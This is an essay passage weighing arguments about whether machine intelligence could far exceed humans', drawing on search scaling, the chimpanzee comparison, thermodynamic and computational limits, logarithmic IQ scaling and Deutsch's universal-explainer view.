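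Pinker's second reply was about searching. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would be "a rounding error" in the time it takes to find the right one. Suppose a search offers b choices at each step. Looking d steps ahead means examining b^d possibilities, so a machine that is s times faster can look k steps further in the same time, where

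b^k = s, or k = log s / log b.

With two choices at each step, a thousandfold speed-up gives k = log 1,000 / log 2, or about 10 extra steps. A searcher who could look 100 steps ahead could now look about 110 steps ahead. A millionfold speed-up would add only about 20 steps.

A commenter on the blog, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that the search would still run a thousand times faster. He and Pinker are both right, because the speed-up is very valuable for problems that were already within reach but nearly useless for problems far beyond it. The machine would take eighteen days to finish a search that would have taken Einstein fifty years. A search twenty steps deeper would have taken Einstein about 52 million years, and the machine would still need 52,000 years.

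Good judgement about where to look helps more than the thousandfold speed-up did. If a searcher can rule out a tenth of the options at every step, the effective number of choices per step falls from 2 to 1.8, and the same effort reaches 118 steps instead of 100. Pinker made the same point when he said that science depends on the quality of an intelligence and not just its speed.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had pulled a "switcheroo", because a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before being sped up. By the formula, if his judgement left him only 1.1 options to consider per step on average, a thousandfold speed-up would add about 72 steps instead of 10. Nobody knows the true average, and it surely varies from problem to problem.

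The dispute therefore depends on what a great scientist would do with far more time. Aaronson accepted that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in his lifetime, but called this "a radical, non-obvious position". The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, and thought the result would be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis agreed that a sped-up Einstein would have produced his famous papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much more would follow.

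Davis's caution is reasonable, because Einstein's discoveries don't show how hard the next ones were for a mind like his. He spent much of his later life on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics, so more time doesn't guarantee more discoveries. But he worked mostly alone, while Aaronson's example includes many different minds that could correct one another.

Pinker's third reply was that science has to wait for experiments. Thinking faster doesn't make particle accelerators or clinical trials produce data sooner. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking can only halve its length. If a tenth is spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project just under ten times faster. But some discoveries need very little waiting. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories on which Einstein based special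 relativity were in place by 1862, 43 years before he published it. A faster thinker might have discovered it then.

If a computer could simulate a brain and run it a thousand times faster, it would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It would outperform us by a very wide margin on any task where success is a matter of thinking time, such as finding a proof that a mathematician would reach in thirty years. It wouldn't be a quality superintelligence, because it would never have a thought that its human original couldn't have had with enough time. (Those who hold that humans can in principle understand anything would say that there are no other thoughts to have.)

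### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Evidence that minds could be better than ours, not only faster, would have to come from elsewhere, and many people look for it in other animals. Humans and chimpanzees are genetically very similar, and our brains are only about four times the size of theirs. Yet humans do algebra and have walked on the Moon. If such a modest change in the brain made that much difference, perhaps another could too.

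Sotala cites an analysis of this gap by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who argued that the brain's organisation must have improved as well as its size. Evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly when larger brains are an advantage, so if size were enough, the change from chimpanzee-like to human minds would probably have taken less time. He also thought the gap ruled out the pessimistic idea that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough to get from chimpanzees to us.

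The comparison with chimpanzees is evidence about the range below us, and a gap below us doesn't prove that there is another above. For example, a programmable computer is far more capable than a pocket calculator, because it can run any program that fits in its memory, while the calculator does only a few fixed operations. But as far as anyone knows, no third kind of machine is as far beyond the computer as the computer is beyond the calculator. Later computers have been faster and had more memory, but they do the same kind of thing. If our ancestors crossed a threshold of this sort when they acquired language or abstract reasoning, a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human could never happen again. The comparison can't show whether they did.

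Another argument is based on how recently humans evolved. MIRI describes us as a young species and says that evolution has only begun to explore the possible kinds of generally intelligent mind. Our ancestors started farming, writing and doing science very soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became capable of it. The first species able to do science is unlikely to be the best possible at it, just as the first person to run a mile in under four minutes was not the fastest possible runner. Roger Bannister beat four minutes by six-tenths of a second in 1954, and the men's record has since fallen by about another sixteen seconds, which is only about 7% of his time. Being first is a reason to think that greater intelligence than ours is possible, but it could be only slightly greater.

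Carlsmith considers the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He cautions that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring control over other species, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also notes that a lone human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

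A more serious objection is that what separates us from chimpanzees may be mostly culture, the knowledge that people pass on from one generation to the next. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues for a strong form of this view, that almost everything you can do that a chimpanzee can't is something you copied from others. Children learn to count to a hundred so easily that it seems natural, but you would probably never have invented counting on your own. The Romans were as intelligent as we are, yet in many generations they never came up with the place-value numerals that schoolchildren now use. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt and build shelters as the Inuit did. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans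 is "small to none".

The Roman example is convincing and shows that much of what looks like brainpower is inherited knowledge, but the essay's conclusion goes too far. According to the essay, natural selection enlarged human brains and adapted them to absorb culture quickly. A chimpanzee raised in a human home with textbooks will still not learn algebra. If intelligence means performance, the ability to learn what others know is a large part of it, and chimpanzees have far less of that ability than we do.

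A rocket engineer can do far more than a chimpanzee, partly because the engineer has a better brain and partly because the engineer can draw on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, while the chimpanzee has very little to draw on. Only the difference in brains is evidence about what a better brain could do. A machine with a somewhat better "brain" might easily outperform any individual human and still add little to what humanity already knows.

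But machines can inherit culture too. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and what one copy learns can be transferred to another without years of schooling. *Limits to Learning* accepts that a machine could be more intelligent than a human, but claims that new knowledge comes from slow trial and error in the real world, which no amount of intelligence can replace. This resembles Pinker's point about experiments. The need for trial and error would limit how quickly a machine could pull ahead of humanity as a whole more than how far it could surpass an individual.

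### Could a computer do what a brain does?

Both the five-step argument and the sped-up Einstein assume that a computer could do what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith deny this in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that engineers would have to emulate the brain to build human-level AI, that emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and that mathematics can't predict complex systems. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, considers this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

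Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they argue that it is a complex system, like the weather. In such a system, the parts can change their functions, a constant flow of energy keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. They think that engineering general intelligence is therefore mathematically impossible, not just beyond current technology, and they compare it to building a perpetual motion machine. They say that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

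Rapaport replied that they have ruled out only the known kinds of model. Their claims about emulation also look doubtful. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build simulated hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a perfect copy of your brain might be impossible even if engineers could build some other system with human-level intelligence.

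AI Impacts illustrates the distinction with a waterfall in which every drop moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls moved over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is physically possible, since it has just happened, but nobody may ever be able to make it happen again. The same might be true of a duplicate of Einstein's brain. Making any waterfall at all is much easier, because countless arrangements of water would do. Making an intelligent machine may likewise be easier than copying a particular brain, although we know much less about which arrangements would work.

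Engineers may not have to imitate the brain's inner workings. Rapaport says that one system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also does so in the same way. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by quite different methods. He thinks most AI researchers want only simulation. There is no standard human brain to copy, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith directly disagree, since they consider routes to human-level AI that don't involve emulation and reject them.

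The Effective Altruism Forum post *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* disputes the need for a predictive model, noting that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model either. Engineers also train neural networks whose inner workings they don't understand. Evolution is an even better example, since it produced crows and humans without any model.

A commenter on that post thought this missed the point. The commenter understood Landgrebe and Smith to be arguing that a neural network has to learn from examples that resemble the situations it will later face. Human life keeps changing, so on this argument no fixed set of examples can represent it, and a trained system will always fall short of us. This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the brain.

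Simon's best reply here is that humans also live among complex systems and don't predict them well. Our best tools for dealing with hurricanes, for example, are imperfect computer models. If such models are good enough for us to cope, they could be good enough for a machine. If they aren't, then we don't cope either, and a machine needn't do better to equal us. Landgrebe and Smith require a machine to have accurate models of complex systems, which humans lack.

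Simon also doubts that digital systems have to be simple. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few fixed rules but can produce extremely complicated patterns. He thinks neural networks show many features of complex systems during training. Together, these replies show that Landgrebe and Smith are far from proving that a computer could not do everything a brain does, though they don't prove that it could.

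If Landgrebe and Smith are right, nobody could run Einstein on a computer, and Aaronson's thought experiment would fail. But greater intelligence would still be physically possible, because brains could be better than ours. Carlsmith mentions that possible brains, as well as possible machines, could be free of some of our limits. A living brain with a larger skull and more energy wouldn't need to run on a computer. Its neurons would still be slow, though, so it wouldn't get the thousandfold speed-up. So even if no machine could think, there would still be a case for minds better than ours, but a weaker one for minds far better than ours.

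### From more to far more

The brain's limits are a reason to expect that somewhat greater intelligence is possible. How much better it could perform depends partly on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best achievable performance. Suppose the best doctors misdiagnose 40% of a set of difficult cases. If the available evidence is hopelessly misleading in 30% of the cases, even a perfect diagnostician would get those wrong, and would make only a quarter fewer mistakes than the doctors. If the evidence is misleading in only 1% of the cases, a perfect diagnostician would make one-fortieth as many mistakes as the doctors. The doctors' brains are the same in both examples, so studying them would not show how much headroom there is.

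It also depends on how much of the possible improvement extra resources would bring. Suppose that nearly all the doctors' mistakes are avoidable, and that each doubling of a machine's computing power removes a tenth of the mistakes that remain. If a machine started level with the doctors and its computing power grew a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, it would still make about 35% as many mistakes as they do (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and get 14% of the cases wrong. If each doubling removed half the remaining mistakes, it would get only 0.04% wrong. Only in the second case would the machine clearly be far beyond the doctors, even though the increase in computing power is the same.

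The argument from the brain's limits therefore supports the "way beyond" claim only with an extra premise, which is that most of the tasks in question leave a lot of room for improvement and that more speed, more size or better design would achieve much of it. The comparison with chimpanzees needs the same premise. Carlsmith says that the differences between brains and computers make "very dramatic differences in ability" an especially salient possibility. He is right to word this cautiously, because a part that works ten million times faster makes a mind far better only if the extra premise is true.

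Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein requires fewer assumptions. If a computer could do what Einstein's brain did, a thousandfold speed-up would give it a very wide margin over Einstein on tasks that need only thought and are judged by how long they take. On problems that Einstein couldn't have solved in a normal lifetime, the margin would be wide only if centuries of further thought kept producing results.

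Tasks differ greatly in how much room they leave for better-than-human performance. AI Impacts notes that people already get most of the available value from choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, so a machine could do these things faster or more cheaply but not much better. In the board game Go, a machine can do much better than people. AI Impacts concludes that there appears to be room for substantially better performance on a wide range of tasks, but says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much.

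## Could physics or computation hold intelligence close to the human level?

Some laws of physics and mathematics apply to every possible mind. To argue from them that intelligence can't go far beyond the human level, someone has to show both that they impose a ceiling on intelligence and that the ceiling is near us. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but light is tens of millions of times faster than a sprinter, so an aeroplane can still go far faster than a sprinter.

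### Hutter's upper bound

Hutter argues that intelligence has a maximum. On the measure he and Legg devised, no agent can outscore AIXI, an idealised agent that uses unlimited computation to make every decision. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could approach its score but never reach it.

Hutter's example is chess. The best way to play is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, assume that both sides always choose well, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. Nobody could improve on this, so intelligence would have an upper limit in a world that consisted only of chess. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but following every line in chess takes far too much computation, so players can keep improving without ever becoming perfect. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably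 not a perfect Go player.

Hutter then asks where humans fall in the real world, which is far richer than chess. We might be so far below the maximum that progress towards it would look to us like an explosion. Or we might be so close to it that a machine with enormous computing power, but no better access to the world than ours, would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Hutter writes that "maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers", which he doubts but can't rule out.

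He gives two reasons for his doubt. First, he knows of no good argument that humans should be near the top even of the range open to biological minds. Second, we are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, so it is plausible that the sequence continues. The second reason has the same weakness as the comparison with chimpanzees, since gaps below us don't prove there is one above us. It would be better to calculate how far away a ceiling is.

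### The energy cost of computing

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, which means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k T ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, as *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reason. The basic laws of physics never destroy information, so a bit that disappears from a computer's memory has to go somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

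The bound applies only to steps that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can work out the input from the output, and in principle the step need not release any heat. The operation AND loses information because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

At the Landauer bound, the brain's 20 watts (20 joules per second) would pay for 20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹), or about 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. (Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives 1.6 × 10²², but his value for the bound is less than half the correct one.)

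To compare this with a brain, we need an estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and gave his estimates in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹.

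If each floating-point operation overwrites a 64-bit number, and so erases 64 bits, 20 watts at the Landauer bound would allow about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Computation needed to match a brain | How much more 20 watts would allow at the bound |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10 million times |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100,000 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,000 times |

Figures for individual brain cells also suggest that the brain is far less energy-efficient than physics allows. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), sending one bit across a synapse takes about 100,000 kT, roughly 140,000 times the Landauer minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel considered it very unlikely that the brain computes near this minimum. The nerves that make a leg kick, for example, use far more energy than such a simple message requires. David Wolpert made a similar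 point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), noting that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along a fibre.

The comparison counts arithmetic but leaves out memory and communication, which often use more energy. In today's chips, fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 trillionths of a joule, over thirty times as much as an operation on 16-bit numbers, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023).

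The estimates of the brain's computation also depend heavily on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg considers a model that tracks the electrical currents in each synapse and needs 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. With 64 erasures per operation, even a perfect conventional computer would need about 190 watts to run it, nearly ten times what a brain uses. But a simpler model needs only 13 operations per millisecond, and nobody knows which details matter for intelligence.

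This uncertainty explains why people reach such different answers. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the brain's capacity would need over 10 terawatts, more than half of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg worked out that, at the efficiency of the average computer of the time, this implied a capacity of about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the same hardware would need only 25 megawatts.

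*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the power that the brain spends on computing and communication, about 3 watts, at only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum of 2.37 watts. But that minimum is for a computer simulating a brain in one particular way, with 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 128 erased bits per operation. A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so the ratio is weak evidence of how efficient it is.

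A machine also doesn't have to solve problems the way a brain does. Sandberg notes that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. In his view, the brain's energy use proves that systems at least that efficient exist, but other designs could be far better or far worse.

### Is the brain already close to practical limits?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues in detail that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a computer of its size. Cannell starts from the energy that real components need. A switch that used only the Landauer minimum would either give the wrong result half the time or take forever. He argues that a reliable switch needs up to about fifty times as much energy. Signals also lose energy along every nanometre of wire, and both brains and chips are mostly wire.

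*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that these are engineering problems, not laws of thermodynamics. A machine can recover part of the energy it uses to hold a bit, so reliability need not multiply the energy needed to erase one. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell responded that his limit was for conventional computers, which erase information as they run.

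A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could get below that limit. But *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that known general methods for making programs reversible can require far more memory or time. Few people have tried to build such machines. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on them, estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Cannell may therefore be right about any computer we are likely to build soon.

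Even so, Cannell's argument is about efficiency, and a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. By his figures, an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than ours would use about 10 kilowatts, as much as five electric heaters, and its surface would give off heat about as intensely as current graphics processors. So his limit would not rule out Aaronson's sped-up Einstein. A millionfold speed-up would take 10 megawatts, and a machine the size of a brain would become hotter than the surface of the Sun, so engineers would have to spread it out.

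The energy required could still make superintelligence expensive. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, and most of the 170 AI chips in a survey it cites fall below even the lower figure. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) concludes that performance far beyond ours would take a large amount of energy on conventional digital computers. These findings are reasons to doubt that such a machine would be cheap, and perhaps that it is technically feasible, but they don't show that it is physically impossible.

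### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Landauer's bound concerns the heat that a computer gives off. Lloyd, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated another limit from the energy that a computer contains. To carry out an elementary operation, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which is shorter for systems with more energy. A system with average energy E can therefore perform at most

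2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that devotes all its energy to computing. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², and that much energy allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Real laptops fall far short of this because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Lloyd warns that computer designers may never reach the limit, however clever they become.

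The true limit may also be lower. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) mentions later work by Jordan showing that energy alone doesn't determine how fast a computer can run. A realistic bound must also account for how densely matter can store information and how quickly signals can travel. But even if these constraints lowered Lloyd's figure by a factor of a trillion trillion, the laptop could still perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations per second, far above all the estimates for the brain. Whether that much computation would be useful depends on the problem.

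### Problems that stay hard

No Turing machine can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop. Computer scientists call such problems *undecidable*. To prove this one is undecidable, suppose that a program H could always make the prediction. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

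Humans can't predict the behaviour of every program either. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that there is no such number. A machine that settled the question would have done something no mathematician has yet managed. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent a machine from solving many more cases than humans do.

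A computer could solve other problems given enough time, but the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a planner has to make 400 yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by trying every combination. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. The universe could have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, according to the formula in *Computational capacity of the universe*. A faster computer barely helps, as with Pinker's search through possible theories.

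People face the same obstacle and get by with shortcuts and imperfect answers, but there are limits to how good a shortcut can be. In one classic problem, you set a row of switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition names three different switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of them is in its named position. Setting the switches by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Computer scientists have proved that no fast method can guarantee a larger share on every list, even when some setting satisfies all the conditions, unless a whole class of apparently hard problems turns out to be easy. On the hardest lists, a superintelligence with limited time might therefore do no better than coin tosses.

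How much greater intelligence can help with a hard problem depends on how useful an imperfect answer is. If a human planner's delivery route is 5% longer than the shortest one, a perfect planner could save less than 5% of the distance. But a proof with one false step fails, so a mathematician with slightly better shortcuts may prove a theorem that no one else can. Greater intelligence can therefore have a large advantage on hard problems in mathematics even if it has very little in logistics.

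Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit forecasts in a different way. Sandberg explains that in such a system, two states that start almost the same move apart exponentially. If a forecaster's measurements are off by e₀, the error after time t is about

e₀ × e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast the system amplifies differences. Suppose that errors double every two days, and that the first measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. The forecast will be useful for ten doublings, or about twenty days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only another twenty days. A mind that made perfect use of the original measurements still couldn't forecast beyond the first twenty.

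There is hardly any room for improvement if human forecasters already get eighteen useful days out of those twenty, but a fair amount if they get five. Some tasks also call for control instead of prediction. A pilot in turbulent air corrects the aeroplane's course as each gust arrives instead of forecasting every one. If an error doubles every second, a controller that reacts ten seconds sooner has to correct an error only about a thousandth of the size. The instability that makes forecasting hard therefore gives an advantage to a mind that can act quickly.

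### Walsh and Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used limits like these to argue against a "singularity", in which machines improve themselves exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. In his "limits of intelligence" argument, he pointed out that any thinking machine has to obey physical laws, although he expected these to restrict electronic machines much less than they restrict brains.

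Walsh also suggests that intelligence might have limits of its own that emerge from its complexity. His example is Dunbar's number. Across primate species, brain size correlates with social group size, which suggests that humans can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near such a limit, but little reason to think that the limit must be far above us.

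Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agreed that limits exist but replied that they may be so far away that we would never notice them. He also argued that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His suggestion that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits from computational complexity is less convincing, because a quantum computer can't solve undecidable problems and nobody knows a fast quantum method for the hardest exponential-time problems.

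Both describe only where the limits might be. Walsh is right that nobody should assume the limits are far away, but his example doesn't suggest that they are close. If the number of relationships an animal can manage rises with brain size, a larger brain could presumably manage more.

Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each improvement to a machine is half as large as the last, the total improvement can never exceed twice the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking series grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. He is right, but the total of that series grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. Growth this slow could still keep machines close to the human level in practice, even though it has no limit.

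### If intelligence grows as a logarithm

A contributor to an online forum about AI has argued that intelligence does grow this way, as the logarithm of the computation and data that go into a mind. The argument starts from how AI systems improve on tests. As developers increase *effective compute*, meaning the computation they use in training, adjusted for better algorithms, a system's success rate on a typical test follows an S-shaped curve. It rises from about 10% to 90% while effective compute grows roughly tenfold. People's results on individual IQ questions follow a similar curve, and the same rise takes about 50 IQ points. If the two curves describe the same thing, then

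IQ ≈ 100 + 50 × log₁₀(C / C₀),

where C is a system's effective compute and C₀ is the amount that gives an IQ of 100.

By this formula, an IQ of 1,000 would take 10¹⁸ times as much effective compute as an IQ of 100, and about a billion times as much training data, because the most efficient amount of data grows roughly as the square root of compute. The contributor estimates that conventional chips could become about 10⁵ times more efficient before reaching the Landauer bound, and guesses that algorithms could improve by another factor of 10⁵. The remaining factor of 10⁸ would have to come from more power and hardware.

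Even a computer that used the Sun's entire output might have only about 10²⁵ times the capacity of all today's AI chips, which would add 1,250 IQ points. An IQ of 3,000 would take 10⁵⁸ times as much effective compute as an IQ of 100, so the contributor concludes that nobody could build such a mind in our solar system.

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 50 points per tenfold increase. The contributor considers anything from 25 to 100 possible. At 100 points, an IQ of 3,000 would take a factor of only 10²⁹, just within the 10³⁰ that the Sun-powered computer with better algorithms would provide.

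The S-shaped curves are also doubtful evidence of a natural scale for intelligence. One commenter objected that they reflect how people design and choose tests. People have little reason to publish results on tests that machines have already mastered, and progress on any fixed test must slow as scores approach 100%. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The contributor replied that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description, because it makes the curves symmetrical and similar in width. That is a good reason to use the scale for existing tests, but not to extend it twenty times beyond the scores of people who have taken them. By the contributor's own account, good data on human IQ exist only between about 70 and 145.

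Another difficulty is that two people can differ by 50 IQ points even though neither brain uses ten times as much energy or has ten times as many neurons as the other. The contributor accepts this and suggests that the more intelligent person's brain uses its resources more efficiently. But if better organisation can improve intelligence as much as ten times the hardware would, the limit on intelligence depends largely on how far organisation can improve. The factor of 10⁵ for algorithms is only a guess.

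Another commenter pointed out that the benefits of intelligence vary by task. Some tasks are practically impossible below a certain level, so a small gain can make a large difference to results. The formula itself implies this. If 50 points raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%, they multiply the odds by 81, so 100 points multiply them by 81², or 6,561. If the best human had one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, a machine 100 points higher would have about an 87% chance. Gaining those 100 points would require only a hundredfold increase in effective compute.

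Even if intelligence grows logarithmically, machines could still be far better than us at a great many tasks. The contributor expects systems with IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 in the early 2030s if current trends roughly continue, to the extent that such scores mean anything. Mathematics and programming would probably come first, because a machine can generate new problems and check its own answers. Progress would be slower in a subject like geology, where new data often have to come from fieldwork.

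## Can humans already understand anything that can be understood?

The universality claim holds that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. Physics allows machines that compute far more than a brain does, but if the claim is true, the extra computation would only bring them sooner to ideas that people could also reach.

### Universal explainers

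The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He therefore calls them universal explainers.

Deutsch explained the argument in an interview with Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). An explanation is a form of information, and the only way to process information is by computation. Today's computers are universal, meaning that with the right program they can transform information in any way that any physical object can. Apart from their programs, they differ only in memory and speed, and he thinks the same is true of brains. People have been extending their memory and speed for thousands of years, with language, writing and now computers. If an alien's theory took up a terabyte and a brain held only a hundred gigabytes, we could add the missing storage.

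Harris suggested that an alien might have as little success teaching us as we would have teaching quantum computing to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold that knowledge, but that installing it would take surgery on a microscopic scale.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to understanding something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that any special hardware for such ideas would be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. He argues that an artificial device could compute the same signals, so a person fitted with one would gain that ability.

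DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, reached a similar view by comparing species. DragonGod argues that a new kind of mind appeared somewhere between honeybees and humans, a "universal learner" that uses language, mathematics and abstraction, and sees no further change of that sort ahead. DragonGod compares this change to the step from a finite-state machine to a Turing machine. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it eventually loses count when checking whether the brackets match in longer and longer formulas. A Turing machine can check formulas of any length. Nobody knows of another step above it, just as nobody knows of one above the step from pocket calculator to programmable computer. On this view, a superintelligence might be just a very clever human with a faster mind, a larger working memory and a longer attention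 span.

A common objection is that an ant's brain may be a universal computer too. DragonGod replies that the relevant difference is the learning software, since you can teach a human, but not an ant, how a universal computer works.

### What the Church-Turing thesis guarantees

Some experts treat the human level as special, which Yampolskiy attributes to the Church-Turing thesis rather than vanity. The thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can carry out any method that a clerk could follow by rote, such as long multiplication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity".

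When Turing wrote, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand. He reasoned that such a person can recognise only so many symbols, see only so much of the page at once and be in only so many states of mind, so a machine could go through the same steps. The idea of a rote method was informal at first, but every attempt to make it exact has led to the same set of computable functions.

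According to the thesis, machines can do whatever clerks can do by rote. The universality claim depends on the converse, that a clerk can carry out any computation a machine can, which is true because a program is a list of exact instructions that a person can follow one at a time. If a superintelligence were a computer program, a patient enough person with enough paper could run it by hand.

The Church–Turing thesis doesn't show that minds are programs. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that it gives no support to that idea, which he regards as an empirical hypothesis. Deutsch relies on the stronger thesis, which Fox also accepts, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch concludes that no program could be more than a machine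 with general intelligence like ours, since no program can exceed a universal Turing machine.

This conclusion doesn't follow. A Turing machine can run both a chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats every grandmaster. The limit on what a Turing machine can compute doesn't rank the programs it can run. Deutsch means that other minds would have the same range of thoughts as ours, not that they would all perform equally well. But he also told Pinker that a universal computer comes with almost no built-in knowledge and needs the right program. So the universality of the hardware can't show that the human program covers every possible explanation.

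### The clerk in the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers without understanding a word. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes advanced technology, replaces the rules with a superintelligent program. In one sense, anyone who can follow the program's instructions then has an intelligence equal in power to any other.

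The essay puts the room's speed at perhaps a quadrillionth of the program's normal speed, so the clerk would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the superintelligence's thinking. Even if he lived long enough to produce a brilliant proof, he could still have no idea what it was about.

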